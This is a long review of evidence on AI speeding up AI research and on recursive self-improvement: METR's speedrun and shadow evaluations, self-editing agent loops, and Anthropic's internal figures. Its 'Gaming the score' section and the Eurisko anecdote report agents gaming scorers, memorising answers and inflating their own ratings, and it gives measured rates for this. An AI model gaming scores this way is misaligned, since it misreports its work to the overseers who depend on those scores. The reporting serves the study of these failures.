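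The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected changes that worked only because they were tuned to the exact finishing line. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

In what METR calls an apple-picking model, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, another run has little left to find. On this account, even if an agent is good value for $1,000, running it a hundred times would not give a hundred times the benefit. This is a problem for arguments that AI could speed up research simply by supplying many copies of a researcher. It is less of a problem if each new AI model can find improvements that earlier ones could not, as happened between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8.

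The speedrun data also provide evidence about β, the measure of how much harder improvement becomes. While training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the human work behind each 1% gain stayed about the same, which implies a β near zero. Both contributors said the remaining ideas were getting harder to find but they had become better at looking. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range. The figures for hours worked come from people's memories and a language model's guesses, and they exclude the published research that contestants drew on.

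The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out too late to be included in the test. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, the problem that held the earlier agents back. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are even newer, so $3,300 is best treated as a figure for spring 2026.

### Shadow evaluations

In the speedrun, someone had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without that help. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if it were a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

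They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, along with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments.

The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected that the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, drew conclusions that did not follow, and added little to earlier work. The writing was also very hard to understand. In the project on tables, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example"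 fallacy.

AI reviewers set up by Kirgis and colleagues had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' engineering was much better. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers, with almost no technical help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

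Two papers are a very small sample. There were five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat failed in much the same way, although the model did find some real-world data. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Several of the project's leaders, as they disclose, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. They have released most of the material so that others can check it.

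The design also has no control group of good researchers given six days and the same budget, and the original authors had spent far longer. The agents had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. So the experiment shows that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a person in the same position.

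AI research looks better when judged by ordinary peer review. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. I would not put much weight on one acceptance or one rejection, but the graders in the shadow evaluations gave specific reasons, which are more useful than the scores.

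Tests can be larger when software does the grading. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open scientific problems, each with an earlier paper and its code and data. Scientists set the conditions for success, and an AI judge checks whether the agent met them and whether the agent's conduct makes the result credible. This avoids the shortage of expert graders, but it requires trusting the AI judge.

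### The November 2026 update

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, compares AI with people less directly. It is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

The horizon has repeatedly exceeded forecasts and the range that tests can measure well. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached about 12 hours, up from five for the model before it, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks left.

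METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

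Models did worse on work that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The weakness that made the shadow papers fail has therefore persisted in newer models, but it seems to be shrinking.

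An AI model with a week-long horizon cannot necessarily do any given week of an employee's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is not a neutral party, having made the complexity argument against an intelligence explosion that Gwern disputed, and some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

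### Whole projects and successive models

A trial can show that AI changes how long a task takes, but the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the gain for research as a whole. The real effect could also be larger than the effect measured in a trial, because people with AI take on projects they would not have started without it. Some developers in METR's study said they had already changed what they worked on.

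The ability of AI agents to choose projects is even harder to test. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents good questions, and METR gave them a contest with a clear goal. In a laboratory, somebody has to decide which questions are worth six days of work, and it may take months to learn whether the decision was right. However, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a good deal of AI development consists of improving results on known measures. Nobody outside the companies knows how much.

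Recursive self-improvement also requires an effect that carries over from one model to the next, but all of these tests keep the model fixed while it works. METR's comparison of several models on NanoGPT shows that newer ones contribute more, but they were also built with more computing power and more human research. To isolate this effect, a company would have to build one successor with AI's help and another without it, then compare how much each contributes to building the next model.

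The NanoGPT runs suggest a possible difficulty for later rounds of self-improvement. METR warns that an agent will have a shorter horizon on a problem other agents have already worked on, because they will have made the improvements that agents find easily. The March 2026 record already included at least one change made by AI. In a self-improving process, every round after the first would start with the previous model's improvements already made, and the new model would have to find ones that its predecessor could not.

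## Systems that improve AI code and training in a loop

The agents in the NanoGPT contest improved a training program but did not improve themselves. Other systems make hundreds of rounds of changes, and a few edit their own code. Most of these systems repeatedly propose a change, run the changed program, score the result, and keep the change if the score went up.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on improving the training code of a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

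The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sorts self-improving systems partly by whether they edit the model's parameters, its instructions and memory, or its harness, the code around a model that turns it into an agent. The self-editing systems below all edit the harness, which takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

### When a loop is recursive

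Under Sunehag's stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, each improved system must be better than the last at making the next improvement, so repeating the cycle is not enough. Simulated annealing, the chip-layout method from the 1980s, also repeatedly proposes changes and scores them, but it is no better at proposing changes after a million rounds than after one.

The old system must also have contributed to the new one. Each improvement is measured relative to the system that produced it, because a fixed target gets easier as the starting point rises. An agent that starts at 70 points reaches 75 more easily than one that starts at 60, even if it is no better at research. Sunehag also shows that the number of steps needed for an improvement of fixed size cannot keep falling. If the improvement first takes 100 steps, that number can fall at most 99 times. A longer sequence of systems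 must therefore produce larger improvements at some point.

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which Solomonoff discussed, was an early attempt at this kind of recursion. It worked with rules of thumb and rated each one according to the discoveries it contributed to. It could also edit the rules, including its rules for making rules. One rule got a high rating by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Huxiu cites this as an example of what happens when a system judges its own improvements.

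Automated architecture search, which became popular in the 2010s, used a more reliable score. In a 2017 system by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google, one neural network proposed designs for others and received a reward based on each design's accuracy after training. But the best designs classified images or predicted text, so they could not design networks themselves.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two later projects that searched directly for better learning methods: AutoML-Zero and the project that discovered Lion, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training). A better optimizer can help train many later models, but neither project showed that models trained with a better optimizer are better at finding the next one.

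### Systems that edit training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps code changes that do well in automatic tests, is more closely involved in AI development. Cunningham and Shetty cite two of its software results from 2025. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup of a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip) used in training Gemini, and it found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Both results were improvements over methods that Google's engineers had designed.

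Google DeepMind estimated that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a feedback loop, as the chip circuit was. But cutting training time by 1% does not necessarily make Gemini better at proposing the next change, and the savings alone don't pass the stricter test.

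Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI, gave its system more freedom. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system rewrote much of the training code for small language models, including the network's architecture and optimizer. It also worked on kernels.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a small model after five minutes of training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
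| NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Average score on 235 kernels (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The previous best on the five-minute task came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on Karpathy's code. Recursive says its solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as that project's solution. The gain on the speedrun, which people had worked on for two years, was under 3%.

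Recursive also started its system from a much weaker program, with an error of 1.059. The system reduced the error to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive concedes that the underlying models may already have known many of the necessary techniques. METR (2026) raises the same concern about the speedrun, because agents may have seen the relevant ideas in public code or published research.

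Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reduced this problem by cutting off internet access, although models could still remember their training data. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from such a contest would work in real model training. Recursive's three results likewise concern only the tasks its system was optimising.

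These experiments show that a loop can improve training code that many people have already worked on. They do not pass the stricter test, because the system that proposed the changes stayed the same. Recursive also has a financial stake in how people interpret its results. Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS* repeated those results when the two companies announced their agreement.

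### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco AI's AIDE² edits an AI research agent instead of training code. In the inner loop, the research agent gets a task and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to write the best code it can. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average grade over a set of tasks, which are graded on data the research agent never sees. The language models and the budget stay the same, so a higher grade cannot come from a better model or more spending.

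In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven of them, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, AIDE² kept only two and four rewrites.

The final agent divides its effort among several strategies, whereas the original always built on its highest-scoring attempt. It also works from a short summary of earlier attempts, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts. Srikanth and colleagues found that one change, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, never affected which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed a whole task if one case crashed, so part of the rise in the grade may come from better scoring.

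The gains carried over to unseen tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a subject the original tasks did not cover. On two of the four, however, an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final agent.

AIDE² does not pass the stricter test on this evidence, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. The improved agents only improved code for the tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which they gave the outer-loop job to the agent from halfway through the run and compared it with the human-built agent, using three 50-step runs for each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but Srikanth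 and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. Their caution is credible because they work for Weco, which would have benefited from a clear success.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own harness, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, and later rounds can start from any of them, which helps it escape dead ends. The original 2025 paper reported that, starting from a simple agent, the system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The paper also reported that the gains carried over to other language models and programming languages.

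The argument that this is recursive is that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this would not hold for most other skills. For example, getting better at poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change one of its steps, in which a procedure written by people used past results to choose what the agent should improve.

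A hyperagent is a single program that combines the part that does the tasks with the part that makes the changes, and it can edit both. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they did much better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, including on held-out tasks. Versions without self-improvement, or without the archive, made little or no progress.

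Zhang and colleagues then had hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the hyperagents that makes changes, which had acquired methods such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking performance.

This is the strongest evidence that any of these systems can pass part of the stricter test, because it separates skill at making improvements from skill at the tasks. But it does not show that every generation was better at making improvements than the one before. The language models were frozen, and in the main experiments people fixed the tests and the rule for choosing which versions to develop further. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The work is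 also not fully independent of AIDE², since Bingchen Zhao is an author of both papers.

Three surveys of the field reach similar conclusions. Chen and colleagues classify nearly all of their 1,250 papers as bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but do not find that self-improvement reliably accelerates. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of 45 systems rely on targets a machine can check, and that the procedure for making improvements almost always stays fixed. The latest version of *Hyperagents*, from November, is newer than all three surveys and makes no stronger claim about acceleration. The surveys cannot cover unpublished work inside leading AI companies.

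### Gaming the score

A loop keeps any change that raises the score, even one that doesn't do the job. Sunehag gives the example of a program that stores the right answers for a test's inputs and gives wrong answers for all others. If this takes less work than writing a correct program, a search for the easiest way to pass will select the program that stores answers. He also discusses reports of a 2026 incident in which most of the agents that tried to cheat a scorer had accidentally been given an impossible task.

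In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, models had passed a statistical test by exploiting the number of samples, without making a real improvement. Prime Intellect therefore required each claimed record to use eight training runs with random seeds that the model could not change. The average error also had to beat the target by a small margin, so that a program with no advantage would pass only about one time in a thousand. An AI monitor that checked the runs every hour found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

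Recursive found a similar problem in the public project it was competing against. Before comparing results, it removed what it called minor reward hacks from the project's best solution and averaged ten runs. Otherwise, the previous best would have looked better than it was, and Recursive's improvement would have looked too small.

Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming directly with a hidden test. They asked their agents to speed up kernels and showed them only how fast each kernel ran on its own. They then put the kernels into real training programs and checked how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the original agent gamed the score in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the human-built agent in 15 (39%). The improvement over the original agent is fairly large, but the final agent differs from the human-built one by only three cases.

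This result is encouraging because AIDE² had not selected its agents for honesty. But the final agent still gamed the score in nearly a third of cases, and a loop that relied on the visible score would have counted those as successes. Hidden scores can also exaggerate progress. The best of 99 noisy grades is likely to be high partly by luck, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

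Even a legitimate score is of little use once a system gets nearly full marks. The University of Cambridge paper *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares such a system to a student who studies only for one exam.

### Growth spurts

A loop can go through the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In a spurt, progress speeds up, then stalls as the parts AI does not improve become a larger share of the total cost.

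Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AI can speed up steps that take 80 of those hours. Each round of the loop takes as long as one training run and halves the time those steps need, but the other 20 hours stay the same.

| Round | Length of training run | Share AI cannot improve | Speedup from this round | Progress per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 20% | 67% | 0.51% |
| 2 | 60 hours | 33% | 50% | 0.68% |
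| 3 | 40 hours | 50% | 33% | 0.72% |
| 4 | 30 hours | 67% | 20% | 0.61% |
| 5 | 25 hours | 80% | 11% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 22.5 hours | 89% | 6% | 0.25% |

The last column gives the continuously compounded growth rate of training speed. The rate rises at first because faster training also shortens the next round. By the fourth round the fixed 20 hours matter more, and progress slows. Training can never be more than five times as fast as at the start, however many rounds follow.

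Sunehag describes the same pattern as an S-shaped curve and notes that a new method can start another period of acceleration. How long progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on how often such methods arrive and how much each one adds.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, which METR also used in discussing its NanoGPT results, gives a further reason for a loop to stall, even if every part of a program has room for improvement. An agent picks the low apples quickly but cannot reach the rest, while people are slower but can reach them all. The share of apples still on the tree is:

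λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, *x_H* and *x_A* are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (*r_A* = 1 and *r_H* = 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars). With $2,000, the agent alone picks 43% of all the apples, while people alone pick 18%. With $20,000, the agent picks 50%, which is all it can reach, while people pick 86%. The best plan is to spend about $2,200 on the agent and everything after that on people.

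In this example, the agent picks 44% of the apples for the first $2,200 but would pick only another 5% for a second $2,200. When people take over, they find the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the agent. The agent causes a jump in progress but no lasting increase in its rate, unlike in most growth models of AI research.

The runs on small language models partly fit this account. Cunningham and Shetty contrast two AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, worth about 1.2% and 0.9%, with Muon, a human-invented optimizer that cut training time by 21%. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 removed 280 training steps on its first day and only 284 in the following week or so. Human researchers might have slowed down too, so the slowdown does not prove that the agent had reached the limit of its abilities. Huxiu reports that most agents in another test, AI4AI-Bench,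 did not modify the core learning algorithm.

Newer agents can do more, however. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, and the later Opus 5 closed 54% in about the same time. Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was mostly solving the easiest of a long list of open problems. Sunehag recounts that by September about 10,000 OpenAI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. Abilities that seemed shallow in the spring can be a poor guide to what the next generation of models can do, at least on problems where a machine can check the answer.

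Cunningham and Shetty model recursive self-improvement by letting the agent grow taller as it eats the apples. Progress can then sustain itself without people only if the apples just above the agent's current reach are dense enough. Suppose one generation raises the agent's reach by 10 points. If the newly reachable apples raise the next generation's reach by another 12 points, gains will keep growing as long as the apples stay that dense. If they raise it by only 8, later gains will shrink and the agent's reach will level off.

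The density can change with height, so an agent might grow quickly through a crowded part of the tree and then stop below a gap, which would be another kind of growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty call this version only a proof of concept, and it leaves out experimental compute. They think agents will find improvements more easily in prompts and harnesses, where tests take little compute, than in pretraining, where it takes a lot to learn whether an idea works at full scale. AIDE² and hyperagents both worked on harnesses, so their gains may be weak evidence of how far a loop could go in pretraining.

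## What AI companies' records show

Most systems that rewrite harnesses or training code keep the underlying language model fixed. But inside an AI company, each new model can help develop its successor, so the company's records are the most direct evidence of how much AI contributes to AI progress. Companies record code changes, headcounts and chip use for ordinary business reasons, but they choose which of these figures to publish.

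### Code written by AI

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May of that year, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or added to its working software. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that the company can trace to Claude. The rest includes code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20%.

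Output per engineer is more informative than Claude's share of the code, which could have reached 80% without anyone getting more done if Claude had only taken over the typing. Lines merged per engineer per day held steady from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. They were about 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

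A report OpenAI released in September includes a chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents (reproduced in Willison 2026). The median researcher spent almost nothing in February, around $150 a day in June and around $600 a day by late August. At the August rate, a researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. People at OpenAI evidently find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research. It can rise without better results if a newer model costs more to run, or if researchers let agents try more things that fail.

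### What eight times as much code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much Anthropic's eightfold figure for code might increase research output. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the two kinds of work substitute for each other fairly easily, producing eight times as much code while the other work stays the same multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to researchers doing all their work 2.8 times as fast.

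This number barely depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers can shift their time. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so researchers should cut coding to about 17% of their time. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and the hours they saved would still raise their research output 2.7-fold. If the elasticity is 2, they should spend 83% of their time on code and write it 4.8 times as fast, which would raise their output 2.9-fold.

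Coding's original share of the work matters much more. If it were a quarter instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.7 instead of 2.8. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked.

A line of code is also probably worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with it, though with only ten such developers the interval was wide (1.2 to 2.6). People also write more code that they don't much need when it takes less effort to write. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic also says that work of this kind would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were presumably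 not worth four years of an engineer's time.

One of Kwa's colleagues objected that the argument for a large uplift fails if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The next table shows that case and two others. Its last column holds experimental compute constant and uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

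| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| It takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| It takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code adds almost nothing | 2.7 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Eight times as much code could therefore mean that progress is only about a third faster. Kwa prefers an uplift of around 2.5 for researchers and argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per engineer was only 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. The table also leaves out AI's help with work other than code, so the true uplift could be higher. But all these calculations assume that researchers divide their time in the way that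 best advances research. If they write more code because it has become more fun, the uplift is smaller.

### Experiments and research decisions

Anthropic has also measured AI's help with experiments. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the training code of a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The company warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs.

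In another experiment, Claude agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

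Anthropic tried to test research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

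The researchers' choices were easy to beat because Anthropic had picked moments when it knew they had gone wrong. In a footnote, it reports running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, where the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would choose better than the researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of their decisions were poor. The second test also suggests that the judge was not simply favouring Claude. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like and uses it to track progress from one model to the next. It is reasonable evidence that the models' judgment is improving.

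Faster coding has already shifted delays to other parts of the work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can follow up on.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question using unpublished data that Anthropic let METR use.

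*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees, and included about fifteen interviews. METR also reviewed figures on headcount and on how staff use AI. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also reviewed measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

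Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to other work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes only the uncertainty in each model's score.

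Other choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. One is what to assume about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Suppose one model can do the 60 easiest of 100 tasks and the next can do the 80 easiest. The size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra 20 tasks are, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so 1.9 is one reasonable estimate among several. Good's argument faced the same problem, since capability has no natural unit.

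When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Underestimating Anthropic's earlier models would exaggerate the acceleration, and an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could do the same. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

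The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. METR was able to add unreleased Anthropic models, dating each by the day most employees got access to it. These models continued the faster trend, and the estimate rose to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier.

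### Computing power and AI's share

More computing power for training would improve the models even if AI gave the researchers no help. But Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so the earlier pace of improvement already reflects steady growth in compute. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that this was not the cause. Kaplan later said that most of the 2026 Claude models took little computation, which is consistent with METR's conclusion, although his remarks also come from Anthropic.

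METR is much less certain about how much AI contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them.

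The 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. The pace would be 1.2 without AI's added contribution, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff estimate much higher speedups, but for their own work rather than the company's progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli considers the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to double its experimental compute too. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, while doubling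 both inputs makes it twice as fast. Measured in doublings, labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of how the company divided its chips. Anthropic may not have been able to move enough chips away from training and customers, in which case AI's share of the acceleration would be higher. If extra chips were worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI still caused the acceleration in one sense. But acceleration that depends on extra chips is not self-sustaining, because chips are an outside input. Anthropic's record can't show that its acceleration is self-sustaining while its staff and computing power are both growing.

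METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life", meaning early indications that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That could be the most important finding for recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

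### The August risk report

METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

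METR calculated that a leading indicator in the private version suggested progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

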